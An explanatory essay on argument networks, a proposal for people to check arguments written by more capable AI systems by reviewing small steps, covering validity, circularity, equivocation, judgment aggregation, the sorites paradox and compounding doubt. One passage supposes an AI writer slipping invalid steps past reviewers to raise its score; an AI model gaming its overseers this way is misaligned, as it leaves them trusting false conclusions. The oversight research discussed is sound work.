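# Argument networks: splitting a long argument into steps that people can review one at a time

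## What an argument network is

An argument network is a long argument broken into small claims and inferences and laid out as a graph, so that a reader can judge each piece without holding the rest in mind. Tor Økland Barstad proposed the idea under this name in *Alignment with argument networks and assessment predictions*, as a way for people to check arguments made by AI systems more capable than themselves. The conclusion might be that a piece of code does what it is supposed to do, that a machine design would work, or that an AI design has some safety property. The method is attractive because someone who agrees with every piece seems to have agreed with the whole.

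Even before AI, readers had to decide whether to accept arguments that were too long or too hard to keep in mind, sometimes with no reason to trust the author. Some arguments are too long to read in full. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been the most famous open problem about prime numbers for a century and a half. He had produced it with the AI model Claude, and it consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. No readable paper came with it. The written version runs to about 60,000 pages (Landymore, 2026, *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*), which would take more than eight years to read at twenty pages a day.

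Yet a day later the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified the proof as correct. Programs checked the steps, so nobody had to follow the argument. People had to answer only the four questions that Torres (2026) lists in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*: whether the statement in Lean means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis, whether the code compiles, whether it actually proves that statement, and whether the proof passes only because of a fault in Lean's checker. This works because every step in Lean follows a rule fixed in advance. Few arguments outside mathematics and computing come in that form. An argument network also divides an argument into small steps, but people judge the steps instead of a program.

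### Claims, steps and validity

A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "31 is prime". An inference passes from one or more claims, its premises, to a further claim, its conclusion. A step is an inference together with the reason why the conclusion follows. An assumption is a claim that the author uses without arguing for it. Many premises are not assumptions, because an earlier step has already argued for them. (Barstad writes "assumption" in both cases, which can confuse.)

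A step is valid if its conclusion could not be false while all its premises were true. Validity does not depend on whether the premises are in fact true. "Every even number is a multiple of 4; 6 is even; so 6 is a multiple of 4" is valid, even though its first premise and its conclusion are false. "Some primes are odd; 7 is prime; so 7 is odd" is invalid, though all three claims are true. An argument is sound if its assumptions are true and every step is valid. The main conclusion, which is the claim the author set out to establish, is then also true.

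This standard is hard to meet outside mathematics, since premises often make a conclusion likely without guaranteeing it. Barstad suggests stating the uncertainty in the claims instead of leaving it in the steps. A network may end in "maybe x", or preferably in something more exact than "maybe", as long as every step meets the standard.

### Nodes and links

Barstad's network has two kinds of node. An assumption node holds a single claim, and the reviewer says whether they agree with it. A step node holds a list of premises, one conclusion, and the reasoning that connects them, and the reviewer says whether the conclusion follows. A link joins two nodes when the conclusion of one is a premise of the other. Several steps can use the same claim, so the graph need not be a tree.

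In Barstad's design, the links between nodes must be explicit so that a program can follow them. The network also clarifies terms where needed and records when two nodes use a term in the same sense. This matters because some faults can't be seen by reading a single node. Suppose one node argues for A from B, and another argues for B from A. Both steps may be valid, but together they give no support for A or B. A program that follows the links will find the loop. For subtler faults, Barstad would ask reviewers extra questions, such as whether the listed premises include everything the reasoning relies on.

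Reviewers judge each node on its own. For example, in a network that argues for P = NP, roughly the claim that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve, the reviewer of the last node judges only whether P = NP follows from the premises shown, not whether it is true. Barstad would prefer reviewers not to know the topic at all. One benefit is that reviewers who can't tell what conclusion an argument is leading to can't let their opinion of that conclusion affect how they judge a step.

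The other benefit is that each review is short. In an unfinished draft, *What if Debate and Factored Cognition had a (mutated) baby?*, Barstad estimates that reviewing one step takes roughly 3 to 30 minutes, while reviewing an entire proof could take anywhere from days to more than a lifetime. Small steps also make it easier to test software that predicts a reviewer's answer. This is especially important because Barstad expects such predictions to supply most of the judgements, with people reviewing a small fraction of the nodes or none.

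Reviewers can never judge a step in complete isolation. Barstad concedes in the draft that a simple-looking statement can refer to very complex ideas, which a reviewer has to understand before judging it. Each node therefore comes with its own explanations, and elsewhere Barstad allows an hour or more for a single small step. Not every inference needs a reviewer. People can approve a general rule of inference, or the claim that a certain program gives only correct answers, and let a computer do the rest.

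The idea has two parents, both of them in the title of Barstad's draft. "Factored cognition" is the name that the non-profit Ought gave to solving hard problems through small contributions from people who do not know the big picture. Ought's *Factored Cognition* sets out a thought experiment. Imagine that you have 15 minutes to answer a question, and can hand parts of it to 100 fast copies of yourself, each of whom also has 15 minutes. Now give every copy 100 copies of its own, and so on. What could this tree of helpers work out, and what would stay out of its reach? Ought was presenting the project by May 2018, as a contribution to Paul Christiano's plan for training AI systems on human reasoning in small, explicit pieces. Barstad narrows the task. What people divide among themselves is the checking of an argument that an AI has already written. (Barstad also points much further back, to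 Leibniz, who hoped that people in a dispute could one day say "let us calculate" and see who was right.)

Argument networks also draw on debate, a protocol in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a weaker judge. The judge hears one exchange, which has to be short, so it covers only one path through the argument. A network sets out the whole argument, with a real or predicted judgement on every node. Competition between AI systems is central to debate but optional in a network, where one system might, for example, extend another's network until it contains a contradiction. Barstad warns that the comparison may misrepresent debate, but guesses that debate would be simpler to get working, would perhaps need less computing power, and might better suit AI systems of about human level. Barstad also guesses that networks, if anyone can get them to work, might handle more complex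 arguments and give stronger assurance against trickery.

### Euclid's proof as a network

Euclid proved that no finite list contains every prime. A prime is an integer above 1 whose only positive divisors are 1 and itself. The proof starts with any finite list of primes. Multiplying them together and adding 1 gives a new number, such as 31 for the list 2, 3, 5. Dividing the new number by any prime on the list leaves a remainder of 1, so no prime on the list divides it. But some prime must divide it, and that prime is missing from the list.

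As a network, the proof has two assumptions and four steps.

| Node | Premises | Claim | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (assumption) | none | Every integer above 1 has a prime divisor. | none |
| 2 (assumption) | none | L is a finite list of one or more primes, and N is the product of the primes on L, plus 1. | none |
| 3 (step) | 2 | N is an integer above 1. | A product of primes is at least 2, so N is at least 3. |
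| 4 (step) | 2 | No prime on L divides N. | Each prime on L divides the product, so dividing N by it leaves a remainder of 1. |
| 5 (step) | 1, 3, 4 | Some prime is missing from L. | By 1 and 3, N has a prime divisor. By 4, that divisor is not on L. |
| 6 (step) | 5, and the fact that 5 rests on nothing but 1 and 2 | No finite list of primes contains every prime. | Node 2 lets L be any finite list of one or more primes, and an empty list misses 2. |

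The reviewer of node 4 would read that L is a finite list of one or more primes and that N is their product plus 1, and would then judge whether it follows that no prime on L divides N. The page would give the reason in the table and define "prime" and "divides". It would not mention Euclid or explain the purpose of N.

The reviewer of node 5 learns even less. That page has three premises: every integer above 1 has a prime divisor, N is an integer above 1, and no prime on L divides N. The page can leave out how anyone arrived at N, because the step doesn't depend on it. A reviewer who suspects a premise is false can still pass node 5, because they are checking only whether the conclusion would follow from the premises.

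Node 1 has no reason attached, so its reviewer judges only whether it is true. If reviewers hesitate, the author can turn it into a step by adding a reason. An integer's smallest divisor greater than 1 must be prime, because any smaller divisor of that divisor, other than 1, would also divide the integer. This step in turn assumes that every nonempty collection of positive integers has a smallest member. The author can keep adding reasons until the reviewers accept the remaining assumptions. Node 2 is an unusual assumption because it only introduces the names L and N. Its reviewer need only check that such a number can always be formed.

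People who explain this proof aloud nearly always skip node 3, but node 5 needs it because node 1 covers only integers above 1. The gap is harmless here because the missing step is true, but someone reading the whole proof fills it in without noticing, and would fill in a false step just as easily.

Node 6 is harder to review than the others because its reviewer has to know that node 5 depends on no assumptions about L except those in node 2. If an earlier step had relied on L containing the number 2, the move from this list to every list would fail. Nobody can check this by looking at node 5 alone, because it depends on how the earlier steps are linked. A program can check it by following the links, as long as the author has listed every premise.

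### Three ways to agree with the whole

People often misread Euclid as saying that N is always prime. Suppose an author builds a network for that claim, with L always consisting of the first few primes. The network keeps nodes 2, 3 and 4, then adds the step "no prime on L divides N, so N is prime." A reviewer who tests this step on the lists ending in 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11 will get 3, 7, 31, 211 and 2,311, all prime. But the step fails for the list ending in 13, which gives 30,031, or 59 times 509.

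Suppose one reviewer stopped at 2,311 and has passed every node. Whether this reviewer has "agreed with the whole" depends on which of three things that phrase means.

It may mean only that the reviewer is on record as agreeing to each step, which is true here. If several people had reviewed one step each, no one would have agreed to all the steps, even though each step had someone's agreement.

It may mean that the reviewer *is committed to the conclusion*. Someone who accepts all the assumptions and the validity of every step cannot deny the main conclusion without taking back something they have said. A reviewer can be committed to the conclusion without believing it. They may have seen the nodes months apart, without knowing that they belonged together, and may say when asked that N is surely not always prime. They can then either accept the conclusion or withdraw an earlier agreement,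 and a sensible reviewer who learns about 30,031 will withdraw. When different people have reviewed different nodes, nobody faces that choice, because no one person has accepted enough for denying the conclusion to be inconsistent.

Or it may mean that *the conclusion is true*. Here it is false, even though the reviewer agreed to every step and is committed to the conclusion. A sound argument has a true conclusion, but a reviewer's agreement is evidence of soundness only to the extent that the reviewer can spot bad steps. A careful reviewer can also rightly reject a network whose conclusion is true, as would happen if the same bad step were put into Euclid's own argument (N is prime, N is not on L, so L misses a prime).

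People checking the work of an AI they do not trust want to know whether its conclusion is true, but a completed review shows whether reviewers agreed with the steps. Barstad does not assume that the AI cares about this difference. The system that writes the network aims for a high score, and an invalid step like "so N is prime" helps it as much as a valid one if reviewers accept it. Barstad would therefore also test whether AI systems can earn high scores for networks with contradictory conclusions.

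## When agreement with every step carries over to the conclusion

A sound argument has a true conclusion. This follows from the definition of validity when the argument is a single step, but it needs a proof when the argument is a network of ten thousand steps. The proof is short, and it is useful mainly because it shows how much we must assume to guarantee a true conclusion.

### The proof

Suppose every premise of a step in a finite network is either an assumption or the conclusion of another step. If all the assumptions are true, every step is valid, and no chain of links leads from a claim back to itself, then every claim in the network is true, including the main conclusion.

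To see why, note that we can always number the nodes so that each step comes after the nodes that supply its premises. At least one node must rely on no other, because otherwise a person tracing the links backwards through a finite network would eventually return to a node they had already passed, which would be a loop. We call that node 1, set it aside, and repeat with the rest.

We can now go through the nodes in order. Node 1 is either an assumption, which is true, or a valid step that needs no premises, so its claim is true. If every claim up to some point in the list is true, then the next one is too, because it is either an assumption or the conclusion of a valid step whose premises all come earlier. So every claim in the list is true, including the last. Mathematicians call this kind of argument induction.

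It also follows that if an argument's conclusion is false, some claim in the list must be the first false one. That claim is either a false assumption or was reached by an invalid step.

The table lists the proof's assumptions and two conditions that matter when people apply it: the main conclusion has to answer the question, and it has to be possible to combine the reviewers' verdicts.

| Condition | Where a breach shows |
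|---|---|
| No claim supports itself | In the links. A program can find it. |
| Each term keeps one meaning | In a comparison of nodes that use the term. |
| Each step lists every premise it needs | At the node. Whether the listed premises can all be true together shows only across nodes. |
| New information cannot undo a step | At the node, if the reviewer is strict. The information that undoes the step is usually elsewhere. |
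| The main conclusion answers the question | At the last node, to someone who knows the question. |
| One person accepts every node, or the verdicts of several people combine | In the full record of who accepted what. |

### Loops and shifting meanings

Suppose a proof has two nodes. In the first, every even number is a multiple of 4, so half of any even number is even. In the second, half of any even number is even, so every even number is a multiple of 4. Both steps are valid, but both claims are false, as the number 6 shows. A careful reviewer would pass both nodes, and there is no assumption to object to. The proof fails because the nodes can't be numbered so that each one relies only on earlier nodes.

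Argument networks handle circular reasoning well. An author can't hide a loop even by rewording one of its claims, because a program would treat the reworded claim as new and find that nothing supports it. The author would then have to either add a step that supports the claim, which closes the loop again, or list the claim as an assumption for a reviewer to judge.

Shifts of meaning are harder to catch. Suppose the claim in one node is that 1 is prime, where a prime is any positive integer with no positive divisors except 1 and itself. The claim in another node is that every integer above 1 is a product of primes in only one way, apart from their order. This node uses the modern definition of a prime, which excludes 1. A third node has both claims as premises. Since 6 is 2 × 3 and also 1 × 2 × 3, it is a product of primes in two ways, so the third node's conclusion is that 6 is not an integer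 above 1.

All three reviewers can pass their nodes without making a mistake. Each definition makes its own claim true, and the last step is valid as long as "prime" means the same thing throughout. The fault is in the links between the nodes, and philosophers call it equivocation. Networks risk this because each node comes with its own explanations. In a toy example in *alignment with argument networks and assessment predictions*, a node about prime numbers refers to two labelled statements that other nodes also use, perhaps under different abbreviations. A program can track the labels and check whether two definitions match word for word, but if the wording differs, someone has to judge whether they mean the same thing.

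### Missing conditions

There is a well-known "proof" that 2 = 1. It starts with two equal numbers, neither of them zero.

1. a = b
2. Multiply by a: a² = ab
3. Subtract b²: a² − b² = ab − b²
4. Factor both sides: (a + b)(a − b) = b(a − b)
5. Divide by a − b: a + b = b
6. Put b in place of a: 2b = b
7. Divide by b: 2 = 1

Dividing by b in line 7 is valid because b is not zero, but line 5 divides by a − b, which is zero. A reviewer who sees only lines 4 and 5 doesn't know that a equals b, but can still reject the step, because it follows only if a − b is not zero and that condition isn't given.

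Suppose the author then adds the premise that a and b are different. The step is now valid, but the new premise needs support, so the author makes it an assumption. One reviewer reads "let a and b be two different numbers" and another reads "let a and b be two equal numbers". Neither has a reason to object, but the two assumptions can't both be true of the same a and b. The proof of the guarantee requires the assumptions to be true together, which nobody can check by looking at a single node.

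The false step in the last section, "no prime on L divides N, so N is prime", also comes from a missing condition. It first fails at N = 30,031. Many people learn Euclid's proof as a proof by contradiction, which begins by supposing that L contains every prime. Under that supposition the step is valid, because if N were not prime, it would have a prime divisor on L, but no prime on L divides N. An author who copies "N is prime" into a network where L is any list of primes has omitted the supposition that made the step valid.

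Each claim must therefore include the assumptions it depends on. Node 5 of Euclid's network should read "if L is any finite list of one or more primes, then some prime is missing from L". The proof of the guarantee then covers node 6 as well.

The effect of rejecting "N is prime" depends on whether the main conclusion relies on it. If an author adds the step to Euclid's six nodes as a seventh that no other node uses, rejecting it leaves the main conclusion with all its support. If the main conclusion does rely on the step, rejecting it leaves that conclusion unsupported. Neither case shows that there are finitely many primes. A program can follow the links and mark which claims have lost their support, but it must not mark those claims as false. The weakest-link rule, which accepts the main conclusion only if every node passes, would reject Euclid's argument because of the unused seventh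 node, unless a program first removed the nodes that the conclusion does not rely on.

### Answering a different question

Someone asks whether a program sorts lists correctly. The network proves, using only valid steps, that the program's output is always in ascending order. This doesn't answer the question, because the output of a program that always returns an empty list is also in ascending order.

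This resembles Torres's first question about the Riemann proof, whether the formal statement means what mathematicians mean by it. One person can check it by comparing the last node with the question, without reading the nodes in between. But that person has to know what the topic is, and Barstad would prefer to hide the topic from reviewers.

### Steps that new information can undo

People who hear that Tweety is a bird, and that birds usually fly, conclude that Tweety flies. They withdraw that conclusion when they learn that Tweety is a penguin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001) calls such reasoning defeasible. Defeasible reasoning includes generalising from examples, relying on experts and inferring the best explanation, so it covers most reasoning outside mathematics.

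By contrast, the conclusion of a valid step still follows when more premises are added, a property logicians call monotony. Modgil draws the same contrast in *Dialogical Scaffolding for Human and Artificial Agent Reasoning*. In classical logic, new information can add conclusions but never remove them, while in practice people withdraw conclusions that conflict with what they have learned. Reviewing one node at a time depends on monotony. Nothing elsewhere in the network can make a valid step invalid, so its reviewer can safely ignore the rest.

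Suppose the argument in one node is that Tweety is a penguin and penguins are birds, so Tweety is a bird. The argument in the next node is that Tweety is a bird and birds usually fly, so Tweety flies. A strict reviewer would reject the second step as invalid. A reviewer who sees only that node and asks whether its conclusion is reasonable will pass it, because the fact that Tweety is a penguin appears only in the first node. Someone who saw both nodes could apply what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the specificity principle, by which a rule of thumb about penguins overrides one about birds in general.

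Logicians let defeasible conclusions build on one another under standard rules such as Cut. Under Cut, if some information supports a claim, and the same information together with that claim supports a second claim, then the original information supports the second claim too. Cut doesn't license the chain above, because "Tweety is a bird" supports "Tweety flies", but "Tweety is a penguin and a bird" does not. Someone who reviews the second step in isolation can't check whether Cut applies, because they don't know that Tweety is a penguin.

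An author can try to make the step strict by listing exceptions: every bird that is not a penguin, not a kiwi, not injured and so on can fly, and Tweety is none of these. Somebody then has to judge the new premise, and the list may never be complete. Softening the conclusion to "Tweety probably flies" is not enough, because news of the penguin undoes that as well. "Going only by the fact that Tweety is a bird, Tweety probably flies" would survive the news, but it no longer says what to expect of Tweety. (How degrees of confidence combine over many steps is a separate problem.)

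Modgil describes another approach, based on a theory by Dung, in which arguments can attack each other. One argument attacks another when, for instance, its conclusion denies something the other relies on. An argument stands only if its defender can answer every attack. The argument that penguins don't fly defeats the argument that birds do, unless someone can attack it in turn, perhaps by showing that Tweety's cage is mislabeled. This allows exceptions, but whether an argument stands now depends on every attack anyone has raised, so a reviewer can't decide that by looking at one node.

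### Several reviewers

A single reviewer who accepts every node is committed to the main conclusion, but a panel that accepts every node may not be, even if all its members judge every node and reason perfectly. Suppose a network argues that a program gives the right answer on every input. Its two premises are P, that the program always finishes, and Q, that whenever it finishes, its answer is right.

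| | P | Q | P and Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | yes | yes | yes |
| Reviewer B | yes | no | no |
| Reviewer C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each reviewer is consistent, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects their combination. Legal scholars noticed this problem, now called the discursive dilemma, in courts, where judges may have to decide whether there was a valid contract, whether the defendant broke it, and whether the defendant is therefore liable.

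Replacing majority voting with another rule does not solve this problem. In *Aggregating sets of judgments*, List and Pettit (2002) considered every rule for turning individual verdicts into collective ones that meets three conditions. The rule must work for any combination of consistent opinions, treat all people alike, and decide every claim by the same method, based only on who accepts that claim. They proved that no such rule can guarantee a collective view that takes a side on every claim, never contradicts itself, and includes whatever follows from it.

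Most of the proof is in the table above, where P, Q, and "P and Q are not both true" each have two supporters. If the rule treats all people alike and all claims alike, only the number of supporters can matter, so it must accept all three claims or none of them. Accepting all three is a contradiction. If it accepts none, it must accept the denial of the third claim, which is "P and Q". But P follows from that, and P is one of the claims it did not accept. The proof extends to larger odd panels by adding reviewers in pairs, one accepting both premises and the other rejecting both. For even panels, it is enough that the reviewers split equally over "P and Q", because the rule must then accept both that claim and its denial, or neither.

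Even when reviewers vote on steps as well as assumptions, majorities can accept all of them and still reject the conclusion. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, three experts consider whether carbon dioxide will pass a certain level by 2050, whether passing it would bring more than 3.5 degrees of warming by 2100, and whether that warming will happen. Majorities accept the first two claims and reject the third. According to the same entry, majority voting can produce a contradiction exactly when the claims under review and their denials include a set of three or more that can't all be true, but where removing any one would allow the rest to be true together. An assumption, a disputed step that uses it, and the denial of the step's conclusion normally form such a set, so majority votes can contradict each other in most networks with disputed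 steps.

A panel can vote on the premises and derive the conclusion from them, or it can vote on the conclusion alone. Voting on a network's nodes is the first procedure. The result is consistent, but it may be a conclusion that nobody believes. List and Pettit imagine three employees deciding whether to give up a pay rise to fund a safety measure. They should give it up if the danger is serious, the measure works and the loss is bearable. Each employee rejects a different one of these premises, so every premise passes by two votes to one and the group concludes that it should give up the pay rise, although all three employees oppose doing so.

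The problem gets worse as the number of nodes grows. If a thousand reviewers each reject a different one of a thousand nodes, every node passes with 99.9% support, but no reviewer accepts the whole argument. List and Pettit prevent contradictions among k claims by accepting only those with more than (k − 1)/k of the votes. Fewer than one reviewer in k then rejects any given accepted claim, so at least one reviewer must accept them all. With a thousand nodes and at most a thousand reviewers, this threshold requires unanimity on every node. Everyone then has to review every node, so the network no longer divides the work.

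Whoever commissioned the review wants its result to be true as well as consistent. *The Discursive Dilemma and Public Reason* (List, 2006) shows that whether it is better to vote on the premises or on the conclusion depends on what reviewers are good at. Suppose each reviewer has a 65% chance of being right about each of two premises, independently of the other premise and of the other reviewers. When both premises are true, a reviewer accepts both with a probability of 0.65 × 0.65, or about 42%. A large panel voting on the conclusion will then almost certainly reject it, even though it is true. Voting on the premises will almost certainly give the right answer, which is a good reason to review arguments in parts.

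But List also gives a case that points the other way. A committee has to decide whether a space shuttle is safe, and it is safe only if every component works. If one is faulty, each expert will probably sense that something is wrong but probably not identify the right component. Say there are ten components, and 15% of the experts blame the faulty one and 5% blame each of the others. Then 60% of the experts think the shuttle is unsafe, yet every component passes with at least 85% of the vote, so voting on the components would launch the shuttle. If each expert had seen only one component, nobody could even have reported a general suspicion.

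### The heap

One grain of wheat does not make a heap. If one grain doesn't, two don't. If two don't, three don't, and so on up to a million. Therefore a million grains of wheat do not make a heap. This is the sorites paradox, named after the Greek word for heap. Historians usually credit it to Eubulides, a philosopher of the fourth century BC, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997).

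Written as a network, the argument has one assumption about a single grain and 999,999 assumptions of the form "if n grains don't make a heap, n + 1 grains don't". Each step combines one of these with the previous result and seems valid. The network has no loop and no obvious missing premise, and a patient reviewer could judge every node alone. If the guarantee applies, at least one assumption must be false, but it is very hard to believe that adding a single grain ever turns something that isn't a heap into one.

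Philosophers disagree about what has gone wrong. Epistemicists hold that "heap" has a sharp boundary that nobody can discover. On their view, a reviewer who passes every node has made a mistake, but no amount of care would reveal where. Supervaluationists consider every acceptable way of making "heap" precise, and count a claim as true only if it is true on all of them. Each way sets a cut-off, so it is true that there is one, but the ways differ on the number, so it is not true of any particular number that the cut-off is there. Some of the assumptions are then neither true nor false, and a reviewer who has to choose between "agree" and "disagree" has no right answer for them.

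Some philosophers think truth comes in degrees. On several of their theories, the heap argument is valid but not all its premises are wholly true. Machina instead calls an argument valid only if its conclusion is at least as true as its least true premise, and the heap argument fails that test. Many steps can each lose a little truth, so looking for a single bad node would be a mistake.

Contextualists think that the set of piles "heap" applies to shifts as people use the word. According to Raffman, when someone considers two neighbouring piles as a pair, it is true that either both are heaps or neither is, but we can treat all these judgements as true together only by equivocating between contexts. If that is right, the paradox breaks the condition that each term keeps one meaning, and reviewing nodes separately makes the change in meaning harder to notice, because each reviewer sees only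 one pair.

An author can build the same kind of chain with "safe", "similar" or "negligible", for instance by arguing that each of a thousand small changes leaves a machine as safe as before. Reviewers can protect themselves without settling the philosophical dispute, because the heap argument also runs backwards, from a million grains down to the absurd result that one grain makes a heap. If two networks have equally convincing nodes but contradictory conclusions, something is wrong, even if nobody can tell which node is faulty. Barstad's test for contradictions looks for such pairs.

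Precise terms also help. If "heap" means at least 100 grains, the claim that adding one grain to 99 makes no difference is false, and its reviewer will reject it. *alignment with argument networks and assessment predictions* raises the possibility of allowing only terms with little ambiguity, though this would probably reduce the number of questions that argument networks could address. Even when a precise definition is available, the conclusion is about piles of at least 100 grains, and whoever asked about heaps has to decide whether it answers their question.

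## How small doubts add up over many steps

So far reviewers have only been able to answer "agree" or "disagree". But people who agree with a claim are seldom certain of it, and someone who is 99% sure of each of 200 nodes may have good reason to doubt the conclusion. Barstad would let reviewers state their confidence, for example by saying that they expect to be wrong at most 1% of the time when they feel this sure. We can work out how much confidence the conclusion deserves if we have such a figure for every node.

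### Adding up the doubts

The doubt about a node is the probability that it is wrong. An assumption is wrong if it is false, and a step is wrong if it is invalid. If the conclusion is false, at least one node must be wrong, so the doubt about the conclusion can't be greater than the probability that at least one node is wrong.

That probability can't be greater than the sum of the doubts. Imagine 100 equally likely cases. If one node is wrong in 1 of them and another is wrong in 2, then at most 3 cases contain an error, and fewer if the two nodes are ever wrong together. A third node that is wrong in 4 cases raises the maximum to 7. However many nodes there are,

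*doubt about the conclusion ≤ doubt about node 1 + doubt about node 2 + … + doubt about node n.*

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013), Suppes first proved this in 1966, and the philosopher Ernest Adams made it central to his logic of uncertain premises. Edgington's *The Logic of Uncertainty* (1995) explains it with a matchbox. If a box 1 unit long holds two matches lengthwise, one 0.9 units long and the other 0.8, the matches must overlap by at least 0.7. In the same way, two claims with probabilities of 90% and 80% must both be true with a probability of at least 70%. In her example, a student reads that either Dullard or Bright will give the logic lecture, then hears from Bright that he won't. A student who is 99% sure of each premise must be at least 98% sure that Dullard will give the lecture.

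Without further information, the sum of the premises' doubts is the tightest upper limit on the doubt about the conclusion. Adams and Levine, in *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences*, state that if the conclusion needs every premise, the doubt about it can equal the whole sum, or 100% if the sum is larger than that. This happens when errors never overlap. Suppose 100 nodes each have a doubt of 1%, and exactly one is wrong in every case. Each node looks reliable, but the argument always contains an error. An author whose nodes each have a doubt of 1% can therefore guarantee something about the conclusion only by using fewer than 100 nodes or by building the argument so that it still holds if some nodes are wrong.

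### Two hundred steps at 99%

A more natural starting assumption is that errors are independent, since it would be an odd coincidence if they never overlapped. Independence means that an error in one node doesn't change the probability of an error in any other. The probability that all the nodes are right is then the product of their separate probabilities. For 200 nodes at 99%, this is 0.99^200, or about 13%. The sum bound guarantees nothing here, because the doubts add up to 200%.

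To guarantee 95% confidence in the conclusion, the 200 doubts must add up to no more than 5%, an average of 0.025% each, or one error in 4,000 nodes. The table gives the probability that all 200 nodes are right, for three levels of doubt.

| Doubt about each node | Guaranteed | If errors are independent | If all errors coincide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0% | 13% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 80% | 82% | 99.9% |
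| 0.025% | 95% | 95.1% | 99.975% |

Independence makes a big difference in the top row and almost none in the bottom row. When errors are rare, two of them seldom occur together by chance, so it hardly matters whether they can occur together at all. An author who wants high confidence in a long chain therefore has to improve the nodes themselves, because proving that errors are independent helps little.

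An error rate as low as 0.025% is hard to confirm. To be 95% confident that a reviewer had reached it, the reviewer would have to judge about 12,000 nodes with known answers and make no mistakes. At three minutes a node, the low end of Barstad's estimate, this would take 600 hours. The doubt can vary from node to node, but a single node with a doubt of 5% would use up all the doubt allowed for the whole argument.

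The product rule still holds when errors are not independent if each node has a 99% chance of being right *given that all the earlier ones are right*. Adams and Levine make the related point that when premises are conditional claims, the product of their probabilities can set the limit instead of the sum of the doubts. Some reports on AI risk multiply the probabilities of their premises on this basis. In a network, though, the reviewer of node 150 would have to estimate its probability assuming that 149 nodes they have never seen are all correct.

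### Accepting every node and rejecting the whole

Someone who is 99% sure of each of 200 nodes may multiply the probabilities and conclude that the argument probably contains an error. This reviewer seems to accept every part of the argument but reject the whole, which an argument network is supposed to prevent. Philosophers have debated since the 1960s whether such a position can be rational.

*The Paradox of the Preface* (Makinson, 1965) describes an author who believes every statement in a new book. Readers found mistakes in the author's earlier books, so the author also believes that this one contains a mistake, and says so in the preface. Each belief seems reasonable, but they can't all be true.

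Henry Kyburg had found a similar puzzle in 1961. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes* presents it with a lottery of 100 tickets and one winner. Suppose it is rational to believe anything that is at least 99% probable. Then it is rational to believe of each ticket that it will lose, and also to believe that one ticket will win. Suppose also that anyone who rationally believes two claims may rationally believe that both are true, a principle called agglomeration. Combining the beliefs one by one then makes it rational to believe the contradiction that every ticket will lose and one will win.

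The lottery player knows that one of these beliefs is false, but our reviewer is more like the author of the book, who only strongly suspects an error.

Kyburg rejected agglomeration, the principle that anyone who believes each of several claims should also believe their conjunction. On his view, people may hold beliefs that can't all be true, as long as they never believe a single claim that contradicts itself. This would let a reviewer accept every node and reject the conclusion. But if people may hold conflicting beliefs, it is unclear why discovering a conflict should ever make them change their minds. Kyburg might answer, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests, that a conflict is tolerable when it involves a large set of beliefs and becomes intolerable as the set shrinks.

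Sorensen raises an objection that applies directly to mathematical networks. A logic student picks 100 statements from a list on which every statement is either a logical truth or a contradiction. The student believes each of the 100 but, out of modesty, also believes that at least one is wrong. If one is wrong, the student believes a contradiction. If none is, the modest belief is a contradiction, because it denies something that could not have been false. Either way, the student breaks Kyburg's rule. People who review the steps of a mathematical proof are in the same position, because each step is either necessarily valid or necessarily invalid.

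Makinson tentatively proposed that each of the author's beliefs is rational but the set of them is not. He admitted the unwelcome result that the author must change some beliefs to make the set rational, even though nothing is wrong with any one of them. Decades later, *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes* (Makinson, 2012) partly rehabilitated the practice of joining beliefs together, as a "lossy" rule, and set out criteria for when someone may reasonably keep an inconsistent set of beliefs.

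Edgington thinks the trouble comes from treating belief as yes or no. Someone who believes things to different degrees can, without conflict, be 99% sure of each node and 13% sure that all 200 are right. Joining two beliefs lowers our certainty only slightly, which is why agglomeration seems right when we try it once, but joining 200 lowers it a lot.

Martin Smith defends agglomeration in *Four Arguments for Denying that Lottery Beliefs are Justified* by denying that long odds alone can justify believing that a ticket has lost. *The Hardest Paradox for Closure* (Smith 2020) defends the same principle against newer paradoxes, using a theory on which a belief is justified if, given the evidence, its being false would call for a special explanation. A ticket's winning needs no special explanation, since some ticket had to win, but a careful reviewer's failure to see an obvious flaw might need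 one. On this view, a reviewer could be justified in believing all 200 nodes together even if an error is likely. But someone deciding whether to run a piece of code needs to know how likely an error is, and a belief with a 13% chance of being right is a poor reason to run it, even if the belief is justified.

All these puzzles combine many uncertain claims. Schechter shows in *Rational Self-Doubt and the Failure of Closure* that doubt can also build up from a single claim. A thinker starts from one justified premise and deduces a conclusion through an extremely long series of small steps, each done competently. Anyone who knows that they sometimes make mistakes should suspect that they have made one along the way, and should not believe the conclusion. So the problem can arise even in a network with only one assumption, and even if that assumption is beyond doubt.

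Edgington's answer is the most useful for reviewing networks, because the sum bound gives the minimum confidence a reviewer can consistently have in the conclusion. Someone who is 99% sure of each of three nodes has to be at least 97% sure of the conclusion. With 200 such nodes, they can consistently reject it. The weakest-link rule, which accepts a conclusion if every node passes, is therefore safe only if the pass mark rises with the number of nodes.

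Her answer has a weakness in long networks, where results depend on small numerical differences. She says they should not, and she grants that people's degrees of belief are not very precise. Hardly anyone can tell whether they are 99.9% or 99.975% sure of something, but over 200 nodes that difference changes the guarantee from 80% to 95%.

### Two paths to one conclusion

A network can contain more than one chain of steps. Suppose a conclusion has two separate three-step arguments, each step has a 90% chance of being valid, and errors are independent, leaving aside doubts about the assumptions.

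Each path holds about 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), so it fails about 27% of the time. Both paths fail together about 7% of the time (0.27 × 0.27), so at least one holds about 93% of the time.

If the two paths share their first step, both depend on that step, which has a 90% chance of holding. Each path's other two steps have an 81% chance of both holding, so the chance that at least one pair holds is about 96%. The chance that at least one whole path holds is therefore about 87% (90% × 96%).

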